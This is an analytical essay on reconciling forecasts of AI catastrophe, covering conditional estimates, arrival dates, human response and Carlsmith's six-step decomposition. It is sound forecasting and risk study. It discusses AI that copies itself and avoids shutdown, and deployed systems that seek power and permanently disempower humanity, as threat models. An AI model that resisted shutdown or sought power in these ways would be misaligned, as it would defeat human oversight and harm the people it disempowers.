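The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to close only 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair, or about 5% of the gap. Most of the disagreement about 2100 would therefore remain whatever happens by 2030. The institute left open how much to trust a group's forecasts for 2100 if it proves right about AI in 2030.

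## Converting between estimates with and without the arrival of advanced AI assumed

One identity connects an estimate that assumes the arrival of advanced AI with the same person's overall estimate.

Let A be the arrival of advanced AI by some date, and C the catastrophe. Either A happens or it doesn't, so

P(C) = P(A) × P(C | A) + P(not A) × P(C | not A).

For example, a forecaster might give a 40% chance that advanced AI arrives by 2070, a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does and a 1% chance if it doesn't. The overall estimate is (40% × 10%) + (60% × 1%) = 4.6%.

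In practice people often multiply P(A) by P(C | A) and ignore the rest. That is exact only if the catastrophe can't happen without A. It could still happen if less advanced AI does the damage, or if advanced AI arrives after the date. The ignored term can't be negative, so the product is a lower bound on P(C). Rearranging gives an upper limit on the chance of arrival:

P(A) ≤ P(C) / P(C | A).

Someone who gives 5% overall, and 20% if AGI arrives by 2070, can't coherently put the chance of AGI by 2070 above 25%.

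### Which system, by when, and how long afterwards

P(A) and P(C | A) must refer to the same kind of AI, and definitions vary a lot. In February 2026 the forecasters on a Metaculus question gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the question's definition as too strict, because it requires general robotic abilities, and too lax, because it doesn't require the system to handle long projects or have new scientific ideas. A system could meet the definition and still be much less dangerous than one that could run a company by itself. Multiplying the Metaculus probability by a risk estimated for the more capable system would overstate the danger.

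The blogger thezvi points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people use "timelines" to mean the time until AI gains some ability, until it takes over AI research, until humans can no longer change course, until AI is visibly in charge or until everyone is dead. Some definitions of catastrophe already include the point when humans can no longer change course. Under those definitions, multiplying the probability of reaching that point by a conditional risk would count the danger twice.

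The conditional risk and the arrival probability must also use the same deadline. A risk estimate that assumes AGI by 2070 should be multiplied by the probability of AGI by 2070, not 2100. Some estimates already include an arrival probability and don't need another. Carlsmith's, for example, includes a 65% chance that the relevant systems become feasible by 2070.

Converting between these estimates also requires knowing how long after AGI arrives a catastrophe would still count. If the deadline for the catastrophe is 2100, AGI that arrives in 2035 has 65 years to cause it, and AGI that arrives in 2069 has 31. If the deadline is 2070, AGI that arrives in 2069 has one year. Some questions set no deadline for the harm, which is easy to miss when they contain another date.

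### The Future Fund's figures

In September 2022 Nick Beckstead, then at the Future Fund, announced prizes of up to $1.5 million for work that would change the fund's assumptions about AI. He published his own probabilities, which he described as fair betting odds, and specified how far an entrant would have to move them to win. The fund's backer, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, soon went bankrupt, and Beckstead added a note saying that the prizes would probably never be paid.

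He gave a 15% chance that humanity would go extinct or "drastically curtail its future potential" because it lost control of AGI, assuming that someone develops AGI by 2070. He put AGI at 20% by the start of 2043 and 60% by the start of 2100, but gave no figure for 2070. To get one, Hadshar assumed that the chance rises in a straight line between those dates. By 2070, 27 of the 57 years have passed, so

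P(AGI by 2070) = 20% + (27/57) × (60% − 20%) ≈ 38.9%,

and multiplying by 15% gives 5.8%. The same steps work for the lower prize thresholds. There was no upper threshold for 2100, but AGI by 2070 can't be less likely than AGI by 2043, which gives a minimum.

| | Beckstead's view | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, given AGI by 2070 | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
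| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | None |
| AGI by 2070, interpolated | 38.9% | 19.5% | At least 45% |
| AGI by 2070, followed by catastrophe | 5.8% | 1.4% | At least 15.8% |

Assuming a straight line changes the result only slightly. Beckstead wrote that his probability per year was about twice as high at the start of the period as at the end of the century. If it falls steadily between those levels and adds up to 60%, the probability of AGI by 2043 is 19%, close to his stated 20%. The probability of AGI by 2070 is 41%, which raises the result from 5.8% to 6.2%.

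His definition of AGI also closes one of the gaps in the product. He meant cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly as that would. AI also counts as AGI if it causes human extinction or drastically limits humanity's potential. This definition rules out an AI catastrophe without AGI, so the product leaves out only catastrophes that follow the arrival of AGI after 2070.

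The more serious problem is that the two 2070 dates mean different things. Hadshar lists the result as "Future Fund, 2070", near Carlsmith's 5% by 2070, but Beckstead's proposition sets 2070 as the deadline for AGI and sets no deadline for the catastrophe. If AGI arrived in 2069 and humanity lost control of it in 2110, the disaster would count towards the 5.8% but not towards Carlsmith's 5%.

The 5.8% is the chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and causes a catastrophe at any time afterwards. It is therefore an upper limit on the chance of a catastrophe by 2070, and a lower limit on the chance of one ever happening. If the 15% also holds for AGI that arrives later, the chance of a catastrophe rises to 9% when arrivals up to 2100 are counted, and to 15% if AGI is certain to arrive eventually.

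### Spreading the risk over the years after arrival

Getting a true figure for 2070 requires an assumption about how soon the catastrophe follows AGI. Let a₁ be the probability that advanced AI arrives in the first year from now, a₂ in the second, and so on. Let F(s) be the probability that it causes a catastrophe within s years of arriving. Then the chance of a catastrophe within T years is

p(T) = a₁F(T − 1) + a₂F(T − 2) + … + a_T F(0).

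Each term is the chance of arrival in a given year multiplied by the chance that the catastrophe follows before the deadline. If all the risk falls in the year of arrival, F is the same in every term, and the formula reduces to P(A) × P(C | A). The risk from AI that falls short of the definition of advanced AI has to be added separately.

The table applies the formula to Beckstead's arrival dates, with a total risk of 15% after arrival. It assumes that the 15% also holds for AGI that arrives between 2070 and 2100, which he didn't claim.

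| When the 15% risk falls | By 2043 | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the year of arrival | 3.0% | 5.8% | 9.0% |
| Evenly over the next 20 years | 1.5% | 4.8% | 7.9% |
| Evenly over the next 50 years | 0.6% | 3.0% | 6.4% |

The 4.8% adds the risk from AGI arriving before 2050 to the risk from it arriving between 2050 and 2070. AGI has a 24.9% chance of arriving before 2050, which leaves at least 20 years before 2070, so the full 15% risk applies and contributes 3.7%. It has a 14.0% chance of arriving between 2050 and 2070. In that case, on average, half of the 20 years have passed by 2070, so the risk is 7.5%, which contributes 1.1%.

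The delay matters most for early deadlines. The fastest and slowest assumptions give figures that differ by a factor of five for 2043 but only 1.4 for 2100. Figures near the top row suit a sudden takeover, and those near the bottom suit a gradual loss of human influence. Beckstead doesn't say in his post which he had in mind.

### The XPT follow-up survey

Few groups have given estimates both with and without assuming that advanced AI arrives. The XPT's organisers asked participants for conditional estimates in a survey between November 2022 and February 2023, after the tournament had ended. Unlike in the tournament, participants got no reward for accuracy and didn't discuss their answers in teams. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so some may have answered before seeing it.

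The survey used nearly the same definition of AGI as Beckstead. It also included questions about transformative AI, which the organisers defined as any year in which the world's real economic output is more than 15% above its previous record. Hadshar reports these median probabilities of extinction. The first row gives the tournament forecasts of only those people who also took the survey, which is why the superforecasters' figure is lower than the 0.38% for the full group.

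| Assumption | Superforecasters, by 2100 | Superforecasters, by 2200 | AI experts, by 2100 | AI experts, by 2200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.225% | Not asked | 2% | Not asked |
| AGI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 6% | 7% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3% | 5% |

The superforecasters' figure was more than four times as high when they assumed that AGI would arrive, and the experts' was three times as high. The superforecasters gave the same answers for transformative AI as for AGI, but the experts' figure for 2100 was half as high for transformative AI. Perhaps the experts saw record growth as a sign that AI was doing what people wanted, since an economy needs to work well to grow by 15% in a year.

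If one person held the superforecasters' median estimates, they could give AGI by 2070 a probability of at most 0.225% / 1% = 22.5%. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median for AGI by 2070 in the same survey was 13%, which is below that limit, so their estimates pass the test. The table shows the same test for the other cases, and its last column shows the risk that must remain if advanced AI doesn't arrive by 2070.

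| Group and assumption | Highest coherent chance of arrival by 2070 | Group's median for arrival | Implied extinction risk by 2100 without arrival by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, AGI | 22.5% | 13% | 0.11% |
| AI experts, AGI | 33% | 20% | 1.0% |
| Superforecasters, transformative AI | 22.5% | 3.8% | 0.19% |
| AI experts, transformative AI | 67% | 15% | 1.8% |

All four pass, but the last column has an odd result for transformative AI. About four-fifths of the risk in both groups comes from futures in which the economic growth that defines it hasn't happened by 2070. Some of that risk could come from transformative AI arriving later. The rest would have to come from AI that kills everyone without first producing an economic boom, which is possible because the definition is based on growth, not on what AI can do.

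Superforecasters' estimates fail the test if we use their answers to other questions about AGI. In the tournament, those who later took the survey gave a 21% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI exists, and 75% by 2100. A straight line between the two gives about 43% by 2070, and multiplying by the 1% risk gives 0.43%, almost twice their overall 0.225%. Their estimates also fail if we use the tournament's question about "advanced AI", which had a median arrival date of 2060. That system only had to pass a two-hour conversation test, answer expert questions, solve programming problems and learn an old Atari game quickly. Superforecasters evidently thought AI would do all this long before it could replace human labour, so the 1% doesn't apply to that system.

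Even with matching definitions, the test is weak because the survey question did not name AI as the cause of extinction. If participants took the question literally, part of the 1% covers extinction from other causes, and the limit on P(A) should be higher than 22.5%. For instance, if AI accounted for half of the 1%, the limit would be 45%, and even the 43% would pass. In the tournament, the full group of superforecasters gave 1% for extinction from all causes by 2100 without assuming AGI, so if they read the survey question literally, assuming AGI may have made little difference to their answers.

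A group's median estimates may also fail to multiply correctly even when each member's estimates do. Suppose three people see no risk without AGI. One gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving and a 0.1% risk of catastrophe if it does, another gives 50% and 1%, and the third gives 1% and 10%. Their overall estimates are 0.09%, 0.5% and 0.1%, with a median of 0.1%. But the median chance of AGI is 50% and the median conditional risk is 1%, which multiply to 0.5%. The fivefold gap arises only because the people who think AGI is more likely give a lower conditional risk.

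Some participants probably were incoherent, though. The superforecasters' median chance of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.8%, but when the same survey asked about the same level of growth by 2100, their median was 3%. The AI experts gave 15% by 2070 and 5% by 2100. Growth that occurs by 2070 also occurs by 2100, so the later figures should have been at least as high. If people can be inconsistent by a factor of three about economic growth, passing a consistency check on extinction risks below 1% is only weak evidence that their estimates are coherent.

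Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, published a similar pair of estimates in 2022. They gave a 38% chance of existential catastrophe from AI if AGI is developed by 2070, and a 25% chance of misaligned AI taking over by 2100. If both estimates covered the same outcomes over the same period, the chance of AGI by 2070 could be at most 66% (25% divided by 38%). Hadshar records that in January 2023 the group gave AGI a 63% chance by 2050 and an 81% chance by 2100. Interpolating linearly gives about 70% by 2070, slightly above that limit. This is not evidence of a mistake, because the 25% covers only one route to catastrophe and has a deadline, while the 38%, as summarised, has no deadline.

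### Old estimates and new arrival dates

An overall estimate of catastrophe goes out of date when expectations about AI's arrival change, even if its author's estimate conditional on arrival still holds. Beckstead's figures are easy to update because he published separately the probability of arrival and the probability of catastrophe given arrival.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives new estimates of arrival dates from a survey of the institute's expert panel in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts gave a 25% chance of it by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60% by those dates. Interpolating linearly between 60% in 2065 and 80% in 2100 gives about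 63% by 2070.

| Arrival dates | AGI by 2043 | AGI by 2070 | AGI by 2070, then catastrophe at any time | Catastrophe by 2070, if the risk is spread over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beckstead, 2022 | 20% | 39% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 27% | 63% | 9.4% | 7.9% |

With the new dates, Beckstead's estimate rises from 5.8% to 9.4%. Some of the rise may come from the panel's definition of AGI, which is easier to meet. The panel requires AGI to outperform a strong professional on 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost of human labour. Beckstead requires it to replace human labour cheaply, or to change the world as much as if it had.

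*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. This estimate dates from November 2026 and is based mainly on METR's finding that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Beckstead's 2022 figures imply only about a 5% chance of AGI by the same date. If the new system counts as AGI in his sense, and the risk of catastrophe given AGI stays at his 15%, the chance that AGI arrives before 2028 and later causes a catastrophe rises from about 0.8% to between 5% and 10%. At that conditional risk, the chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and causes a catastrophe can't exceed 15%, however soon AGI comes.

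These very early dates are controversial. They also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so the overall chance of arrival before 2028 is lower if a slowdown is likely. thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, a less demanding milestone, somewhat below 50%. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter real-world tasks than such forecasts assume. But Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated that progress most. This is a good reason to distrust the XPT superforecasters' 13% estimate for AGI by 2070.

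The update's weakest assumption is that the conditional risk stays at 15%. If AGI comes sooner, there is less time for safety research and regulation, which could raise the risk. Evidence from the AI systems that exist by then could raise or lower the estimate.

The conditional risk is an average over arrival dates, so it could also change if the expected dates changed, even if the risk for each date stayed the same. Suppose Beckstead had put the risk at 20% if AGI arrived before 2043 and 10% if it arrived between 2043 and 2070. His arrival dates give the two periods about equal weight, so the average would have been his 15%. The panel's dates give more weight to the later period, so the result would be 9.0% instead of 9.4%. If AGI were certain to arrive before 2043, the result would be 20%, above the supposed maximum of 15%.

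A conditional probability also doesn't measure cause and effect, a well-known problem discussed in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. For example, a lack of government regulation might make AGI arrive early and would also make a catastrophe more likely. A forecaster who learns that AGI is coming early should use the higher risk estimate. But someone deciding whether to delay AGI needs to know how much the delay itself would reduce the risk, which the conditional probability doesn't show.

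Superforecasters' answers from 2022 and 2026 give a rough test of whether the risk conditional on AGI can be held fixed. In 2022 they gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI exists. In 2026 the superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave AGI about an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, with a median date of 2047 if it does, which implies about a 40% chance by 2047. If the two definitions are similar, the chance of AGI by mid-century had roughly doubled. If the risk from AGI had also stayed the same and nearly all the danger came from AGI, their earlier 0.73% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 should have risen to about 1.4%. The superforecasters in the institute's survey of May and June 2026 gave 0.88%, according to the news site Insider.gr. They may have come to think AGI less dangerous, expected much of the danger from lesser systems all along,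 or raised their AGI forecasts without working out what that implied for the risk of catastrophe.

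## What the estimates assume about human response and other catastrophes

An estimate of AI catastrophe also depends on how hard people will try to prevent it and whether another disaster could destroy civilisation first. Authors rarely state their assumptions about either.

### Business as usual and realistic effort

In *The Precipice*, Ord is unusually clear about the effort he assumes. His estimates already allow for humanity starting to take the risks seriously, and he writes that they would have been "substantially higher" if he had assumed business as usual, with concern and spending unchanged. He compares humanity to someone playing Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, who he thinks will remove one before pulling the trigger. In a six-chamber revolver, that halves the risk from one in three to one in six, which is his estimate of total existential risk over the century. Ord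 doesn't make the same comparison for AI alone, but if the response halved that risk too, his business-as-usual estimate for AI would be about 20% instead of 10%.

Christiano has estimated the chance of AI takeover both with and without efforts to prevent it. In the comments under his 2023 post, he compared his 22% estimate, which assumes realistic efforts, with perhaps 50% if there were no policy effort at all. He then corrected the comparison, because the 50% was for takeover by AI systems that humans build, and his figure for that with realistic efforts was 15%. If people continued to make no effort indefinitely, he thought takeover would eventually be 80–90% likely, provided nothing else went wrong.

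Christiano also doubted that "no effort" describes a fully coherent situation. Companies would fix some dangerous behaviour because they want to sell products that work, and it is hard to draw a line between voluntary measures and regulation. In the case he had in mind, police forces and armies still bought AI systems and used them to enforce the law and win wars, but governments passed few new laws on AI. Someone else's "no effort" could easily include more or less than that. *Success without dignity*, for example, gives humanity a "nontrivial" chance of avoiding takeover even if the research fields and communities focused on misaligned AI barely grow and make no surprising discoveries. That future still includes some effort, so the claim doesn't bear directly on Christiano's 50%.

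### Default-path and all-things-considered estimates

A default-path estimate is the probability of catastrophe if people do not respond adequately. An all-things-considered estimate also takes into account how likely they are to respond. If an adequate response would prevent the catastrophe, the two are related by

p = P(response fails) × P(catastrophe | response fails).

Two people can hold the same beliefs about AI risk and publish estimates that differ fivefold. Suppose both think the human response has a 20% chance of failing, and that catastrophe is 95% likely if it fails. One publishes the default-path figure, 95%, and the other publishes the all-things-considered figure, 20% × 95% = 19%.

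The 95% comes from a reader who replied to Christiano's post and put the risk of extinction, takeover or disempowerment at 95% or more if AI governance was absent or mostly ineffective. The reader was reluctant to estimate the chance of an effective response. Christiano's 22% is close to the 19% in the example, so the published 95% and 22% alone don't show a disagreement.

The rest of the exchange does show a real disagreement about AI. Christiano thought that his 50% and the reader's 95% reflected different views of how hard it is to prevent a takeover. He suggested that someone confident that the problem is real and hard to fix might double his estimates, which would turn 22% into 44%. On that rule, the disagreement explains about a factor of two in the apparent fourfold gap, and the rest comes from comparing a figure that includes the human response with one that doesn't.

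Even this division is uncertain, because "the response fails" is a different condition from "nobody responds". The reader explained that the 95% estimate assumed that whatever people tried would be insufficient, given how hard the problem turned out to be. A failed response is evidence that the problem is hard. For example, suppose the problem is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that without an effective response a takeover is 95% likely if it is hard and 5% likely if it is easy. The risk if nobody responds is then 50%. If people respond and fail, the problem is probably hard and the risk is close to 95%, so one person could consistently give both figures.

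At the extreme, someone might call a response insufficient only if catastrophe follows. P(catastrophe | response fails) is then 100% by definition, so only P(response fails) is informative, and the reader didn't supply it.

### Responses of different sizes

Real responses can also succeed partly. With several possible levels of response, R₁, R₂ and so on, the overall probability is

p = P(R₁) × P(C | R₁) + P(R₂) × P(C | R₂) + …

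Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes five levels of human response. In Plan A, strong international cooperation gives ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years, and in Plan C a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months. Plan D leaves the work to a small team with little support from the rest of its company, and Plan E involves almost no dedicated effort. The estimated risk of AI takeover ranges from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E.

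One author's estimates therefore differ more than tenfold across plans, and neither extreme is that author's P(doom), which also depends on how likely each plan is. With these risks, moving ten percentage points of probability from Plan E to Plan A would lower P(doom) by 6.8 points.

### Conditions in recent warnings

Several warnings from 2026 are explicit about the human response they assume. When Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, he wrote that he expected humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if developers built it "without more robust alignment", and that most people could then die, Axios reported. This describes what he expected if alignment did not improve, without giving a probability that developers will build superintelligence or that alignment will stay as weak as it is.

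Coxon wrote in his resignation post that the world did not seem on track to prevent a global race, and that preventing one might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", according to Fox Business.

By November, in the introduction to his Hinton Lectures, published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), Christiano had put the chance of AI takeover at something like a coin flip if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses, but gives no figure for that case in the introduction. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) also reports the 50% and quotes the host as saying Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence "powerful enough to overthrow the government" within a year if there is no slowdown.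 The one-in-three figure is about what AI could do, so it is not a probability of takeover.

Readers can easily miss the conditions attached to a warning when the speaker doesn't state them or when other people repeat the warning without them. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes Christiano as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", but doesn't say whether he was taking a human response into account.

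The table shows what the main figures assume.

| Estimate | Outcome | Assumed response |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | Humanity takes the risks more seriously |
| Christiano in 2023, 15% | Takeover by AI that humans build | Realistic efforts |
| Christiano in 2023, 50% | The same | No effort |
| Christiano in 2026, about 50% | AI takeover | None that slows or complicates development |
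| Marcus Williams, 70% | Extinction within three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Greenblatt, 7% | AI takeover | Strong international cooperation |
| Greenblatt, 75% | AI takeover | Almost no dedicated effort |
| Hubinger, over 10% | Extinction within ten years | Not stated |

Christiano's estimate of the risk with no safety effort at all may be higher now than it was in 2023, even though both his figures are 50%. The newer figure assumes AI is built as fast as possible, which could still involve some safety work.

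The meaning of Hubinger's figure depends on whether it already includes the expected human response, which is unstated. If that response halves the risk, as in Ord's image, a default-path figure would imply an all-things-considered risk of more than 5%, while a figure that already includes the response would imply a default-path risk of more than 20%. Axios reports that he also said Anthropic has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, which is compatible with either reading.

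The distinction matters less if the author thinks a response is unlikely. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% without a slowdown and 10% with one. Their overall estimate is 46% if they think a slowdown has a 10% chance of happening, and 30% if they think it has a 50% chance.

### When a warning changes the outcome

A warning can lower the risk it describes by prompting people to act. Coxon's post had more than 110 million views within days, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, was convening a briefing for senators on the dangers of AI, according to Axios. Christiano is also trying to prevent what he predicts. In *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, Raj quotes him as saying that the industry is not on track to make the risk acceptable, and that he joined the board because OpenAI could "significantly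 reduce risk" if it "rises to the occasion".

Warnings are hard to score because they can prompt a response that lowers the risk. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a researcher publishes a 50% estimate of catastrophe if governments don't respond, but they do respond, the risk falls to 10% and humanity survives. The researcher scores 0.25, while a sceptic who said 1% scores 0.0001, even though the researcher may have been right about the risk without a response.

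The fair way to score a conditional forecast is to cancel it if its condition isn't met. A warning about what will happen if people don't respond adequately would then never be scored if it prompted an adequate response.

Humanity's survival is also weaker evidence about who was right if people have responded to the risk. Suppose the researcher's 50% and the sceptic's 1% both estimate the risk without a response. If nobody responds, survival is about twice as likely on the sceptic's estimate (99% against 50%). If a response cuts the risk to a tenth of its original level, survival is 99.9% likely on the sceptic's estimate and 95% likely on the researcher's, so it barely favours the sceptic.

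An all-things-considered estimate has a different difficulty, since it should allow for the effect of its own publication. Suppose the risk is 50% if nobody worries, and falls as the published figure q rises, so that the actual risk is 50% × (1 − q). An author who publishes 50% brings the risk down to 25%, and the published figure is then wrong. The only accurate figure is the one that solves

q = 0.5 × (1 − q),

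which is about 33%.

Sometimes no published estimate can be accurate, because the estimate itself affects how governments respond. If governments act only on estimates of at least 20%, and acting cuts the risk from 50% to 10%, then every estimate below 20% is too low and every estimate of 20% or more is too high. A single author seldom has that much influence, but the combined warnings of many prominent researchers might.

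Forecasters can receive a score on an extinction question only if humanity survives, so someone who cared only about their score should always answer 0%.

An author may lower an estimate because the risk has fallen or because new evidence shows that it was smaller all along. Ord's *The Precipice Revisited* illustrates both reasons with climate change. Cuts in emissions reduced the risk, and scientists also ruled out some of the most extreme estimates of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. Only the second reason suggests that the earlier estimate was too high.

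Ord's AI estimate already allows for a human response, so action by governments and companies is a reason to lower it only if they do more than he expected. In his 2024 talk, he welcomed improvements in governance, including the Bletchley Declaration and the new national AI safety institutes, but thought the race between large companies had made things worse. He called the overall picture for AI mixed and gave no new number.

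### Disasters that come first

The other unstated condition is that nothing else ends civilisation before AI can. Statisticians call events like these, which prevent one another, competing risks. A patient who dies in a car crash can't later die of cancer, so fewer people die of cancer than would if cancer were the only cause of death.

Let h₁ be the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe and h₂ the yearly probability of another disaster that would prevent it. If both stay constant and at most one happens in any year, the chance that the AI catastrophe comes first, within T years, is

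h₁ / (h₁ + h₂) × [1 − (1 − h₁ − h₂)^T].

Without the other disasters, it would be 1 − (1 − h₁)^T.

Ord's figures show that accounting for other catastrophes can make very little difference to an AI estimate. He gave a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe from unaligned AI over the century, 1 in 30 from pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from climate change and nuclear war. If he estimated the AI risk without considering the other three, including them would lower it from 10% to 9.8%.

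The correction is bigger when the risks are larger, and it also depends on their timing. Suppose someone gives AI takeover by 2100 a 50% chance if nothing else interrupts, and gives other civilisation-ending disasters a 30% chance. If both risks are spread evenly over the period, the chance of AI takeover falls to about 43%. It falls to 35% if the other disasters would all come before advanced AI, and stays at 50% if they would all come afterwards.

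The condition also determines how to combine estimates for separate causes. Estimates that each assume no other disaster should be combined with the formula for independent risks. Estimates of which disaster comes first can be added, because only one can be first.

### The Samotsvety estimate

Samotsvety (2022) gives a 25% chance of misaligned AI takeover by 2100, "barring pre-APS-AI catastrophe". APS systems, a term from Carlsmith's report, have advanced capabilities, can plan, and are strategically aware, meaning they understand how gaining power would affect what they can achieve. The condition excludes only disasters that happen before such systems exist, so the 25% already allows for the chance that a later disaster, such as a nuclear war, prevents a takeover.

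Eleven forecasters gave estimates ranging from 3% to 91.5%. The combined estimate was 14% among the five who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before joining the group.

Their other answers give a rough idea of how much it matters to assume no earlier catastrophe. They put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at 81% with that assumption, and the chance of AGI by 2100 at 73% without it. If the two terms meant the same thing, the chance of avoiding an earlier catastrophe would be 73% / 81%, or about 90%. The five forecasters' figures, 77% and 86%, give the same result. A 10% chance of an earlier catastrophe seems high, since Ord's estimates of existential risk from causes other than unaligned AI add up to only about 7% over a century. However, a nuclear war could delay AI past 2100 without being an existential catastrophe, and some of the gap may come from differences in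 wording.

Dropping the condition would lower the estimate from 25% to 22.5% (25% × 90%), a much smaller change than moving from the full group to the five forecasters. The condition also cannot explain why the 25% is so far above the XPT superforecasters' 2.13% for AI catastrophe by 2100, because the chance of an earlier disaster would have to be more than 90% to close that gap by itself.

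## Step-by-step decompositions that start and stop in different places

Some authors split an estimate into steps, give each step a probability and multiply the probabilities. This shows their assumptions and makes the estimate easier to criticise. It doesn't make the estimate easier to compare with others, because another author's steps may start from a different event, stop at a different outcome, or attach different conditions to a step that sounds the same.

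### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith's 5% is the product of six probabilities. Each is conditional on every earlier step having come true, and all six have the same deadline, 2070.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (capable AI that can plan and understands what it could gain from power) | 65% | 65% |
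| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
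| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe, and 79 percentage points of that come from the first three steps, before any system has done harm. He thought that collections of specialised tools might do the useful work without being APS systems, that ordinary testing would expose many problems before release, and that liability and public anger would deter some developers.

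The 13.5% for the fourth step is the chance of damage equal to about six Hurricane Katrinas. Many separate thefts and acts of sabotage could add up to that much damage, yet Hadshar lists the figure beside forecasts of mass death.

A chain that follows only one route to an outcome gives a lower bound on its author's overall estimate, because other routes could lead to the same outcome. Someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, deploy a dangerous one by accident, or lose control of a less advanced system. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. In comments on his 2021 post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he doubted that these routes made up more than half of the risk, which would put his total at no more than about 10%.

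He gave no new figures for the steps when he raised the total to more than 10%. Small changes could produce that increase. For example, 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46% for the first five steps, with the sixth unchanged, multiply to 10%. But the old 13.5% for trillion-dollar damage doesn't fit the new total well, because existential catastrophe would then have to follow such damage at least 74% of the time, compared with 38% in his original figures. The original total wasn't firm, since his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

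### Superforecasters on the same steps

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, put the six steps to superforecasters under a $231,000 contract with Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer. The forecasters answered alone in September 2022, then challenged one another's views on a shared platform and made their last updates in May 2023. Carlsmith reports the final medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

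| Step | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 20.8% | 58% | 41.8% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25% | 10.4% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

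After the first three steps, the superforecasters' running product is twice Carlsmith's. The two are close after the fourth step, trillion-dollar damage, so the estimates would roughly agree if both chains stopped there. Carlsmith's product is ten times higher after the fifth step and 25 times higher after the sixth.

Part of the final gap between Carlsmith and the superforecasters comes from the sixth step, which Carlsmith regards as largely a matter of philosophy and ethics rather than forecasting. If the superforecasters had accepted his 95% for that step, their product would be 0.5%, a tenth of his.

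Good Judgment also asked directly for the probability that all six steps come true. The median was 1%, five times the product of the step medians. The median for the whole chain need not equal that product, and the individual answers from September 2022, which Carlsmith published, suggest that this matters a lot here. At that stage the product of the step medians was the higher figure, at 0.9%, compared with a median of 0.3% for the whole chain.

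More than half of the 21 forecasters in that first round gave an overall figure that matched the product of their own steps, apart from rounding. A few gave figures far from that product. One person's steps multiply to 0.4%, but their overall figure was 15%. Another's multiply to 0.007%, with an overall figure of 5%. Perhaps they were thinking of catastrophes that the steps leave out, or trusted their overall impression more than their steps.

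In a separate question without the steps, the superforecasters estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2200 from AGI that people have lost control of, assuming that AGI exists by 2070. Their median was 6%. They gave AGI by 2070 a 40% chance, and multiplying the two figures gives 2.4%, twelve times the product of the six steps.

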